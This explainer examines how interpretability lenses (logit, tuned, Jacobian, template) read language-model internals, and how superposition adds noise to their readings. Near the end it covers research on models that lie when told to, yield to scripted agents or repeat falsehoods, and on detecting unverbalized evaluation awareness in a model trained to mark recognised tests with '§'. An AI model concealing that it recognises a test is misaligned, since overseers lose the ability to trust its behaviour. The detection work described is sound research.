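The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and later angles follow the same rule. Two planes that share a line and meet at 60 degrees have principal angles of 0 and 60 degrees, so their RSS (readout subspace similarity) is 0.75. Identical subspaces have an RSS of 1.

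The choice of k affects the result. For two random subspaces, the average squared cosine is k divided by the number of dimensions. Their RSS would be at most about 0.39 on average with k at 15% of the dimensions, and at most about 0.71 with k at 50%. Lombardo and colleagues found that small values of k gave noisy curves, while large values made all layers look alike. They mainly used 5 to 15% of the dimensions.

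In all eight models, the RSS rose over the early layers, stayed nearly level and then fell. Lombardo and colleagues divide the network accordingly:

| Phase | Average share of layers | RSS | Tuned lens's top token matches the final one | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 20% | Rising | From 20% to 35% of positions | The model collects candidate tokens |
| Hoisting Overriding | 59% | Nearly level | Up to about 56% | One candidate gains on the others |
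| Focal Convergence | 21% | Falling | Higher still | The model writes the winner in a form W_U can read |

Deeper models had a longer middle phase, but their other two phases were only slightly longer. Each additional layer lengthened the middle phase by an average of 0.89 layers in the Qwen2.5 models and 0.62 in OLMo2. Lombardo and colleagues infer that larger models use their extra depth mainly to choose between candidates.

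The accuracy measurements fit this interpretation. At layer 1, the final token was about twice as likely to be among the lens's top five as to be first. By the last phase the ratio had fallen to between 1.2 and 1.5, so tokens that had been among the leading candidates increasingly moved into first place.

The geometry is weaker evidence because the procedure splits the RSS curve at the middle layer and finds one bend in each half, so it always returns three phases. Simple one-peaked curves fit the data well (R² of at least 0.75, usually above 0.9), but a smooth curve with one peak doesn't have to consist of three separate stages.

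Lombardo and colleagues also found that each layer's update was nearly perpendicular to the state it was added to, which they regard as consistent with superposition. But unrelated vectors would also be nearly perpendicular, since two random vectors with 1,536 entries have an average absolute cosine of about 0.02. They note that their interpretation of the phases is based on correlations, without interventions.

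### The bias in early layers

In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix A_l has little effect in roughly the first third of the layers. The tuned lens and the logit lens disagree strongly there, but removing the bias b_l from the tuned lens reduces the KL divergence between them to almost zero. The two lenses read directions for the same token that have an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. At these layers, the tuned lens predicts the model's output better than the logit lens only because of the bias.

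This could mean that the tuned lens's predictions at these layers don't depend on the text, but a constant can also uncover information specific to a text. In the example with the offset, the logit lens returns "dog" for both the "cat" state and the "dog" state until the offset is subtracted. A bias that subtracts the offset makes it possible to tell the two states apart, yet removing that bias would restore the logit lens's errors exactly, just as in Claude.

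We can distinguish the two cases by keeping the bias and swapping the states of different texts. Agreement with the model will stay the same if the lens merely repeats a constant guess, but will fall if the bias removes an offset that had obscured the text's own contribution. Training also starts from the identity, so a matrix close to the identity could mean either that no better linear correction exists or that training didn't move far enough to find one.

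The Claude result matters for earlier evidence about frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues interpret the common words that the tuned lens finds in early layers as the model's statistical guesses, and they tested whether the lens was supplying these words itself. In one test, they found that each token's average probability was similar under the lens and at the final layer. However, a lens that ignored the hidden state and always gave the final layer's average probabilities would also pass this test perfectly.

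Second, they trained a new lens with "the" weighted only a thousandth as much in the loss. "The" was still the second most common top token in the early layers. This is better evidence, because training did little to teach the lens that word specifically. But the bias b_l has far fewer entries than there are tokens, so it can't set each token's score independently. Cancedda found in Llama 2 that the direction W_U reads most strongly mostly tracks token frequency. A bias along such a direction would raise "the" along with other common words, even if "the" hardly counted in training.

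Gupta and colleagues also argue that a bias introduced by the lens should appear at every layer, because the loss is the same at each one. However, a fitted map would favor frequent words only where it could extract nothing more useful from the state, so the effect should appear mainly in the early layers. None of their tests removed b_l.

The bias could also affect the RSS. Lombardo and colleagues leave b_l out of the measure because it shifts every state by the same amount. The RSS also does not depend on the size of C_l. If C_l were close to zero in the early layers of Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, its strongest directions might largely reflect noise from training. Neighbouring subspaces would then have little in common at first, and the RSS would rise once the corrections became substantial. This would produce the first phase without any reorganisation in the model. It is unknown whether this happened,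 but plotting the size of C_l by layer would help settle the question.

### Constant guesses and lookup tables

The result from Claude can't be carried over directly to the 20% in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2. It comes from a different model, and it compares whole distributions, while Lombardo and colleagues count matching top tokens. A common baseline would make the two easier to relate. The simplest one always guesses the same token. Let x be the current token and y the model's final top token. The best constant guess is right as often as the most common y occurs:

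constant score = max over y of P(y)

A lookup table knows the current token and returns the most common y for it. It ignores all earlier context. Its score averages over the current tokens:

table score = sum over x of P(x) × max over y of P(y | x)

For example, suppose a text contains four current tokens, all equally common. After "of", the model predicts "the" 40% of the time. After "New", it predicts "York" 50% of the time. Its most common prediction appears 20% of the time after a full stop and 10% after "cat". The table scores the average of these, 30%. If the model predicts "the" only after "of", always guessing "the" scores 10%. A table never does worse than the constant guess, because it can return the same token for every x.

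Gupta and colleagues provide figures for estimating the constant score. "The" makes up 4 to 5% of tokens in English Wikipedia and is the most common final prediction of Pythia 6.9B. The ten most frequent tokens make up about 24% of the text but 33% of the model's predictions, because taking the top token at every position yields common words more often than they occur. If "the" is overrepresented to the same degree, always guessing it would match the model's prediction at about 6% of positions.

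That is well below 20%. The top-five results support the same conclusion. If the final token is in the lens's top five twice as often as it is first, it is in the top five at 40% or more of positions. In Pythia, the ten most frequent tokens account for only about a third of the predictions, so a fixed list of five could match no more than that. The comparison is rough, because Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 have different vocabularies and Lombardo and colleagues also used code and scientific papers. Still, the lens at layer 1 of their models probably uses some information about the text.

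The information a fitted map uses at layer 1 could be just the current token. The state there still largely identifies that token, and the map can turn this into a prediction. A map could even do this from the embedding, before the model has computed anything. If e_x is the embedding of token x and w_y is the column of the unembedding matrix W_U for token y, a map with matrix A and bias b gives y the score (A e_x + b) · w_y, leaving out the normalisation. These scores form a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. A has far fewer parameters than there are pairs, so the entries can't all be chosen freely, but the map can still store common patterns, such as "the" after "of".

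Published work gives only indirect evidence of how well such a table would match a large model. Nguyen (2024, *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*) approximated transformers with rules based on how often short sequences occur in the training data. The rules' top token matched the model's at 79% of positions in simple children's stories and 68% in Wikipedia. A table based on one token would match the model far less often, because the rules could use several tokens of context and Nguyen chose the best rule for each position after seeing the model's prediction.

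*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) compares full models with bigram predictions, which are based on the current token alone. The comparison uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes next. The correlation between the two was 0.63 for Pythia 1B, so bigram predictions account for about 40% of the variance in that model's surprisal. For GPT-2 large, it was 0.58. This suggests that the current token matters a good deal, but these correlations can't be converted into how often the bigram prediction and the full model have the same top token.

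Their main experiment suggests that the model makes such predictions itself, and does so early. They searched for small sets of weights that reproduce bigram predictions when all other weights, apart from the embeddings and normalisation, are set to zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights were enough for a correlation of 0.96 with bigram surprisal. The first layer's MLP contained more of these weights than any other block. Removing them from the full model drastically worsened its predictions, and it generated incoherent text that repeated a single common token. Removing an equally large random set had almost no effect.

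Chang and Bergen also fitted linear maps from each layer's states to the final states and measured how much these maps rotated the states. In GPT-2 large, the median rotation fell from 70.5 degrees before the first layer to 46.3 degrees after it. The set of weights for bigram predictions reproduced much of this change on its own. At layer 1, a tuned lens may therefore be translating a bigram prediction that the model has already made, or it may be computing one from the current token.

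Fitting a lens to the raw embeddings would help distinguish what the map recovers from what it supplies. The embeddings contain only the current token and, in some models, its position, so any improvement over a constant guess comes from what the map computes from that token. If the score rises at layer 1, the first layer has contributed something, though perhaps only by making the same bigram prediction easier for the map to produce.

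### Which matches depend on context?

Gupta and colleagues report that ten common tokens make up three quarters of the tuned lens's top predictions at layer 1 of Pythia 6.9B. They also report that the final layer replaces almost 80% of these predictions and nearly all of the predictions of rare tokens. The lens's top token therefore matches the final one at roughly 15 to 20% of positions, close to the lower figure for Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, and most of the matches involve those ten tokens. If the newer models are similar, their matches at layer 1 are also mostly words like "the" and punctuation marks.

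Answers that span several tokens show a related pattern. Gupta and colleagues studied three-token factual answers, such as "New York City", in Pythia 6.9B. On average, the first token became the tuned lens's top prediction at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. The words "New York" alone make "City" likely, while predicting "New" requires recalling the fact. The prediction that depends most on wider context thus appears last, although by layer 12 the model could already have used more than the current token.

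The 20% therefore shows that an affine map can often guess the final token from the layer 1 state, probably more often than a constant guess would. It doesn't show that the model has already computed its final prediction at that layer, because a guess based on "of" can match a prediction that the model later computes from the whole sentence. It also doesn't show that superposition is why the logit lens misses the token.

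The middle layers are stronger evidence that the logit lens misses something. A table based on the current token scores the same at every depth, but Lombardo and colleagues' lens rises from 20–33% at layer 1 to about 56%, while the logit lens stays at 10% or below. A map with only the current token might improve somewhat if later layers stored that token in a more convenient form, but it is unlikely to improve this much. The layers have therefore probably added information from the context that an affine map can use and W_U can't yet decode.

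One could measure how much of the score depends on context by counting only the positions where the model's final prediction differs from its most common prediction for the current token. The lookup table always gives the most common prediction, so it scores zero on these positions. A fitted map could still get some of them right by chance or because it reproduces the table imperfectly. Scoring the lens fitted to raw embeddings on the same positions would give an estimate of how many. Any further matches would have to come from something the model had added to the state.

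## What does a map taken from the model's own derivatives show?

A tuned lens can agree with the model because of its fitted map rather than because of the state it reads. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the map instead of fitting it. They calculate how a tiny change to a middle-layer state would change the states at the end of the network, and build the map's matrix from those responses. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) do this for Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and call the result the Jacobian lens.

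### From derivatives to a lens

A derivative is the change in a function's output per unit change in its input, for very small changes. When the input and output are both vectors, the derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the effect of input j on output i.

In the two-token example, W_U reads "cat" from the first entry of the state and "dog" from the second. Suppose an earlier layer stores "cat" as (0, 3), and the later layers turn every state (x, y) into (y, −x). Raising y by 1 raises the first output by 1, and raising x by 1 lowers the second output by 1. The Jacobian therefore has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying it by (0, 3) gives (3, 0), which W_U reads as "cat".

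Since a transformer's last state is h_l plus everything the later layers add, its derivative with respect to h_l is

∂h_L/∂h_l = I + ∂(later additions)/∂h_l

The logit lens ignores the later additions, which amounts to using I as the whole Jacobian. The Jacobian lens includes how these additions change with the state, but it misses any part that is the same for every input, because a constant has a derivative of zero. If the later layers always add (0, −5) to cancel an offset of (0, 5), the Jacobian is still I, and the lens still reads the state (3, 5) as "dog". A tuned lens could correct this with its bias, but it could also use the bias to favour common words. The Jacobian lens has no bias, so it can do neither.

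A state also affects later positions, because attention heads copy information forward. Gurnee and colleagues therefore measure the effect of the state at position t on the final states at t and at every later position t'. They average over both positions and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, taken from text similar to pretraining data:

J_l = average of ∂h_L(t')/∂h_l(t) over t, t' ≥ t and prompts

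The derivatives come from backpropagation, the procedure that also computes gradients during training, with one backward pass for each entry of the final state. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the default lens stops one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier. Each layer gets one square matrix, which replaces all the layers after it:

JacobianLens(h_l) = Norm(J_l h_l) W_U

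Apart from the normalisation, the score of token y is the dot product of h_l with a fixed vector, J_l^T w_y, called the token's lens vector. Here w_y is the token's column in W_U, and the superscript T means swapping rows and columns. Researchers can use the lens vector to change a state as well as to read it.

### Why one prompt isn't enough

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a direction's general effect on the model's output with its effect in that particular prompt. Take "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", where the model has to identify the spider and answer "8". Pushing the state towards "spider" may mainly raise the score of "8" here, but in a text about venom or silk it would raise the scores of other words. Suppose that in each of ten texts the push raises the score of a different word by 3 and that of "spider" by 1. "Spider" comes second in every text but first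 on average, with a mean increase of 1 compared with 0.3 for each of the other words.

Including later positions matters because a model usually starts using a concept before it outputs the word for it. A high score means the state tends to make the model output the word, either now or later. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), accordingly describes the Jacobian lens as decoding "computational dispositions" and the logit lens as tracing predictions.

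The details of the averaging seem to matter little. Gurnee and colleagues got similar results when they counted only effects on the same position or only effects on later ones, held the attention patterns fixed, or used medians instead of means. With as few as ten prompts, the lens beat the other two at finding intermediate concepts.

Averaging can also hide an effect. When Yang and colleagues told Llama either to answer honestly or to lie, a true statement called for opposite answers in the two conditions. If a direction raises "True" in half of all texts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect on "True" is zero, even if the model uses it every time. Instructions to lie are rare in ordinary text, so the lens would probably show the effect that such a direction has in honest text.

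### Mars and red

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a prompt that leads to the answer "red" through an unstated intermediate concept, "Mars". They number layers by percentage of depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the network. The Jacobian lens's top-ranked word changes from "color" to "Mars" to "red" as depth increases. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onwards.

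"Mars" appears further down the tuned lens's list on some layers, but the loss penalises ranking it first. Suppose the model's final distribution gives "Mars" almost no probability. A lens that matches this distribution has a loss of zero. If it moves 30% of its probability to "Mars" and scales down everything else, its loss rises by log2(1/0.7), or about 0.5 bits. Once the state shows that the answer will be a colour, spreading probability over likely colours gives a lower loss than putting it on the planet. Gurnee and colleagues explain the early "red" as the tuned lens predicting the kind of token to come and then giving the most likely one of that kind. It does the same on their other prompts, where it gives the next letter of a protein sequence or the next whitespace in a poem.

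Fitting also attributes information from elsewhere to the state. Suppose a final value is x + u, where x is in the state being read and u arrives later from another position. If u equals x on average, the best linear fit multiplies x by 2, while the derivative with respect to x is 1. The fit predicts better, but half of its prediction is an estimate of u, which hasn't yet reached this position.

An early "red" under the tuned lens is therefore poor evidence that the model has already found the answer. In another example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". Under the Jacobian lens, 21 reached the top of the ranking around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced each value with another, one layer at a time, at different depths. The replacements affected the answer at the depths the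 lens had indicated.

### Six sets of prompts

For a broader comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts whose intermediate concepts they knew in advance: two-hop questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry and typos. Each concept was a single token that was neither in the prompt nor the predicted output.

| Measure | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
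|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the intermediate concept | Best on all six sets | Better than the tuned lens | Worst |
| Change in the output when the concept's lens vector is removed, on two-hop questions | About twice as large as with the others | Smaller | Smaller |
| Answers changed by swapping one concept for another | Most, in all three models tested | Fewer | Fewer |
| Agreement with the model's next-token distribution | Worst through most of the network | Usually better than the Jacobian lens | Best at every depth |

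A concept counts as found at k if it is among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. The recovery score in the first row is the area under the curve of the share of concepts found against log k, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first gets 1. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens modestly on two-hop questions and associations, and by a wide margin on the other four sets. The tuned lens found almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the researchers read the state at a full stop or a line break and the next token carried little information.

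Counting a success at any layer favours lenses whose top token changes with depth, because each change is another chance to match the right word. A tuned lens whose top token is "red" at every layer effectively gets one chance. With a large vocabulary and a small k, random changes would rarely produce the right word, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The first and last rows also measure different abilities. A lens that ranks "Mars" first scores lower on next-token agreement because "Mars" isn't the next token.

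The result of the removal test partly follows from how the lens works. The lens vectors are the directions that affect later output most directly on average, so removing one should change the output more than removing a vector chosen some other way. Gurnee and colleagues also use a more specific test, in which they measure the state's components along two lens vectors and swap them. The swap succeeds only if the model gives the answer that fits the new concept. In the prompt about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" and "ant" changed the top answer from "8" to "6".

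On 50 two-hop questions, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping answers, by a median of about 17% of the depth. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had the answer, and that the swaps didn't simply replace one answer with another, as they might have if the lens vector for "spider" already contained part of "8".

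### A small part of the concept vector

The lens vectors account for only a small part of how Claude represents a concept. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to talk about a concept, recorded its state just before it responded, and subtracted the mean state for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the resulting concept vector with the best positively weighted sum of 16 lens vectors. In the median case, this sum accounted for 6 to 7% of the concept vector's squared length.

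To see which part of the concept vectors mattered, they told the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. When it would have answered "Soccer", for example, they swapped the representation of soccer for that of rugby at every token position. The new item reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials with pure lens vectors, 59% with only the lens part of the concept vectors, and 5% with only the remainder. When they also held the concept's lens components at their original values in every layer, swapping the remainder had no effect.

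Gurnee and colleagues scaled all the changes to the same size, so the comparison concerns directions, not the amounts in which they naturally occur. A part with 6.5% of the squared length has about a quarter of the length, so they enlarged it almost four times as much as the remainder. The directions were also chosen for their effect on the model's words, so it is unsurprising that they control which word it outputs.

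Their experiment on 90 two-hop questions is more informative, because the intermediate concept never appears in the model's output. For each concept, they averaged the states from prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracted the mean over all concepts. A sum of 25 lens vectors accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of the resulting vector's variance. Swapping this part for another concept's produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 61% of trials, about as often as swapping the pure lens vectors (60%). Swapping the remainder instead did so in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when they held the concept's lens components fixed.

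So the remainder contains information about the concept, and later layers seem to convert some of it into the form the lens reads. The lens can miss such information at one layer and find it at a later one.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Performance hardly changed on sentiment classification or on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its intermediate steps.

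### Information the lens doesn't show

The model can use information that never appears in the lens. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage with regular line breaks. When they asked it to continue the passage, it broke the lines at about the right width, yet no numbers appeared among the lens's top three tokens at any position. When they asked for the line length, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered "46". Swapping the lens vectors of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not change where the model broke the lines.

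Even when a concept appears in the lens, the model may not depend on that representation for its current task. "Spanish" appeared in the readings of a Spanish passage whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answers about the passage's language and about famous authors who wrote in that language, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

A similar gap appeared between the lens and linear probes with the lens part removed. On past-tense sentences, the reading of a probe for tense rose by six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the lens's list. When the model was told to imagine that JavaScript code was Python, "Python" rose in the lens, but the reading of the probe for real Python code hardly changed. So "Python" in the lens doesn't show that the model has classified the code as Python.

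In the first third of the layers, the lens returns mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers lack concepts that the model could put into words or store them in a form that the lens can't read. Their evidence for a change around layer 38 comes from replacing a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. As they varied the mixture, the state in early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other, but from about layer 38 it switched abruptly. They measured this without the lens, so the lens can't have created the change. But the smoothly varying early states carried information about both countries, so the test doesn't show that those layers are empty.

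The vocabulary also limits the lens, because each lens vector belongs to one token. "Blackmail" appears only as the fragments "black" and "ext", and a reader has to guess that "prompt" and "injection" belong together. Even a full list of words wouldn't show how the concepts relate to one another. A concept with its own token can still be hard to swap. Swaps gave the intended answer in 42 of 48 trials with facts about countries, but never with number words at normal strength. The model may compute with small numbers in some other form, or outside the directions the lens covers.

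To find longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built what they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote passages that stopped just before the word. The vector for a word w is

t_w = (Σ_l + λI)^(−1) (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the mean state at the end of the passages for w, μ is the mean for all words, and Σ_l is the covariance of the states. The small number λ keeps the matrix inversion stable. The inversion in effect divides by the covariance, so directions that vary a lot in every text don't dominate the result.

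The template lens averages states and uses no derivatives. Stein's lemma implies that averages and derivatives would give the same result if the states followed a normal distribution and the output depended only on the state being read. Neither condition holds exactly, and the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. But it found concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as the concepts got longer. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the template vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the Jacobian lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names did not.

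### Tests on other models

An independent test on GPT-2 small and medium found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens. A simple error in the readout is unlikely, because the code reproduced the logit lens exactly when J was set to I. One measure was the rank each lens gave to the model's own next token. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse on this measure at all 11 layers, with median ranks in the thousands at early layers, compared with 1 to 43 for the logit lens at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worst at predicting the next token. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less for the Jacobian lens to correct.

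The Jacobian lens's poor result for tokens one to five places ahead is harder to explain, because its derivatives include effects on later positions. In GPT-2 small, its log probability for these tokens was 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens's, so the geometric mean of its probabilities was lower by a factor of at least about 3,000. A uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary scores −10.8 nats. The Jacobian lens therefore did worse than a uniform guess unless the logit lens gave the right tokens a geometric mean probability of at least 6%, which is unlikely several places ahead. A lens can score below a uniform guess only if it gives high probability to wrong tokens.

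The lens isn't designed to give well-calibrated probabilities, and it averages effects over all later positions, not just the next five. That could explain the loss, but so could a poor estimate of J. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the typical rank of the next token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. Very large vectors at the start of a text, like the one Cancedda found in Llama 2, could have distorted the average. Nobody tested whether the lens found intermediate concepts in these two models, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models represent such concepts the same way.

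Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, did look for intermediate concepts, in four open models and with hypotheses registered in advance. A typical question asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, so the unstated concept was "Spain". After the model had answered correctly, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. In the cases where it gave in, Ni and Zou measured how often the original concept was among a lens's top 100 tokens and subtracted the rate for an unrelated one:

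| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Better lens when comparing ranks without a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 | Jacobian lens |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 | Neither |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.24 | 0.05 | Logit lens, slightly |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.03 | 0.00 | Jacobian lens |

For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou used separate data to choose layers where the Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens, so these rows show only that this advantage persisted when the model gave in. They chose Gemma's layers without looking at the logit lens's results.

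The last column matters for what counts as hidden information. In Gemma, the logit lens also ranked the original concept above the unrelated one, but usually outside its top 100. The concept would therefore seem hidden from the logit lens to anyone who read only the top of the list, even though comparing ranks reveals it. With a cut-off at the top 10, even the Jacobian lens scored only 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the other three models.

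A model could score low without having permanently lost the concept. When Ni and Zou hid Llama's earlier answer from it, its score rose from 0.03 to 0.25. When they instead told the four models which answer to give, the score was close to zero for three of them. A model that only has to repeat an answer may not compute the intermediate concept at all. Ni and Zou therefore treat only a high score as informative.

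Their results also depended on which version of a model supplied the derivatives. When they read the instruction-tuned Gemma with a lens made from the base model, the score fell from 0.24 to 0.11. Tuned lenses transferred fairly well from LLaMA to Vicuna, but that comparison measured agreement with the model's output, not recovery of intermediate concepts.

In a test on Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, the Jacobian correction seems to have mattered little. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) gave the model prompts that contained a falsehood. In 25 cases, the model repeated the falsehood even though the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer highly in intermediate layers. Removing the component along the falsehood's lens vector restored the correct answer in 11 of these cases. Removing a random direction, or the lens vector of an unrelated word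 or of the correct answer, never did. Davide and Collovà report the same success rate, 44%, for directions taken straight from W_U. They intervened in layers 19 to 29 of 32, and in Claude the Jacobian lens and the logit lens increasingly agree at such depths.

A reading can also depend on the words that researchers look for. To detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens's log probabilities for "fictional" and "simulation" with those for 100 unrelated words. This score separated positions that another interpretability tool had flagged from those it hadn't, with an AUC of 0.853. This means that a randomly chosen flagged position had an 85.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one, compared with 50% for guessing. The flags were based on the tool's written descriptions of activations, which may be wrong.

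Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used a label from the model's behaviour instead. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to include "§" in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They used the lens to predict the symbol from states just before the reasoning began. A score they attribute to Anthropic had a median AUC of 0.531 across four benchmarks, while a score with a longer word list reached 0.717 using the same lens and states.

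The higher figure is the best of 22 scores at the best of 11 positions, so it would probably be lower on new data. Donnelly and colleagues also applied the base model's lens to the retrained model, which may have weakened the readings, as it did in Gemma. The best of ten linear probes reached 0.661 at the same position. On one of the four benchmarks, neither word list did better than chance.

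## How does superposition hide a feature?

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all score a token by taking a dot product of the state with a fixed vector, apart from the normalisation and any constant. A dot product picks up everything in the state that isn't perpendicular to that vector. So even a lens that points in the right direction for "Paris comes next" measures other features whose directions overlap with it. Some overlap is unavoidable if a model represents more features than the residual stream has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The error that overlap adds to a lens's reading is called interference.

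### A small model that learns to share dimensions

A model that predicts text can use far more properties of the text than a residual stream of a few thousand dimensions can represent with directions at right angles to each other. Most of these properties are rare. For example, few tokens refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause about music. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied what training does in this situation, using networks small enough to inspect completely.

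The input to their network is a list f of feature strengths. Each strength is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h and then reconstructs it:

h = W f

f' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

Column w_i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. To reconstruct feature i, the network takes the dot product of h with w_i, adds a learned constant b_i and applies the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, in which each feature has a weight I_i for its importance:

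loss = average over inputs of the sum over i of I_i (f_i − f'_i)²

When the network has two dimensions for five features, the number it stores depends on how sparse the features are. When all features are always active, the network gives each of the two most important ones its own dimension and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions, however sparse the features are.

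### Why sparsity makes sharing affordable

Elhage and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the loss into two parts. For the version without the ReLU, it is roughly

sum over i of I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + sum over i ≠ j of I_j (w_i · w_j)²

The first sum falls when the network represents another feature, and the second rises when directions overlap. Without the ReLU, the error from overlap always cancels the benefit of storing an extra feature.

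The ReLU removes much of this error when only one feature is active. If w_i and w_j have a negative dot product, feature j pushes the reading of the absent feature i below zero, and the ReLU resets it to the correct value, zero. A negative b_i lets the ReLU remove small positive overlaps too, although it also weakens the reading of feature i when that feature is present. The remaining errors come mostly from inputs with several active features, which become rare as sparsity rises. With five features, at least two are active on 8% of inputs at 90% sparsity and on only 0.1% at 99%.

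The smallest example has two features in one dimension. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) let each feature independently be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and store both in the single number h = f_1 − f_2. ReLU(h) then returns f_1 and ReLU(−h) returns f_2, except when both features are active and cancel out. This happens with probability p², so the total expected squared error is 2p². Storing only one feature and always reading the other as zero gives an error of p. Storing both therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below 1/2, and at p = 0.01 the error is 50 times smaller.

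Cancellation can also destroy information. Three features can be stored in two dimensions as vectors 120 degrees apart, and the ReLU recovers each one perfectly when it alone is active. But if all three are equally active, their vectors add up to zero. This is the same state as when none is active, so no method of reading the state can distinguish the two inputs.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their toy model results apply to real networks. The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, but it doesn't show how much superposition a language model contains.

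### How much noise does the overlap add?

Suppose a state with d entries contains m features, each with a strength f_j and a direction w_j of length 1:

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_m w_m

Taking the dot product with w_i gives

w_i · h = f_i + sum over j ≠ i of f_j (w_i · w_j)

The strength of feature i comes through in full, because w_i · w_i = 1. The sum is the interference. If the directions are random and independent, each dot product w_i · w_j has an average of zero and a variance of 1/d. The variances of independent terms add up, so k other active features of strength 1 produce interference with a variance of k/d and a typical size of

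noise ≈ √(k/d)

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) derives the same variance and shows that errors much larger than typical are about as rare as under a normal distribution.

In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions and 100 other active features, the noise has a standard deviation of √(100/4096), or about 0.156. If each of 50,000 tokens has a direction of this kind, and the state contains "Paris comes next" with a strength of 0.5, then the reading for "Paris" averages 0.5 and the readings for absent tokens average 0, all with that same standard deviation.

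A reading of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations above zero. An absent token has only a 0.07% chance of reaching it, but among 50,000 tokens about 34 do, and the highest reading is typically about 0.66. "Paris" is therefore usually missing from a list of the top ten tokens. Its rank also varies a great deal from text to text. It comes first or second if interference raises its reading by one standard deviation, but some 700 absent tokens rank above it if interference lowers its reading by the same amount.

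A test for "Paris" alone doesn't have to compare it with 50,000 other tokens. With a threshold of 0.25, halfway between the values for absent and present, the test misses "Paris" in 5.5% of the states that contain it and wrongly reports it in 5.5% of those that don't. This is one way a probe can find information that a ranked list doesn't show. But if only one position in 1,000 contains the feature, this threshold produces about 55 false alarms for every real occurrence, so the test works best when the researcher already knows which positions to check.

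Ranks can also exaggerate how suddenly a prediction appears. If later layers double the strength of "Paris" from 0.5 to 1, its average reading rises to 6.4 standard deviations, and its rank in the lens goes from about 35th to almost always first.

These figures are based on 100 active features, a number chosen for illustration rather than measured in a model. All 100 have the same strength, and none represents a token in the list, since such a token would score about 1 and rank above "Paris". The directions are treated as random, although similar tokens tend to have similar columns in W_U. The normalisation matters less because, as Vompa notes, rescaling the state changes the signal and the interference by the same factor.

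### Why one matrix can't undo it

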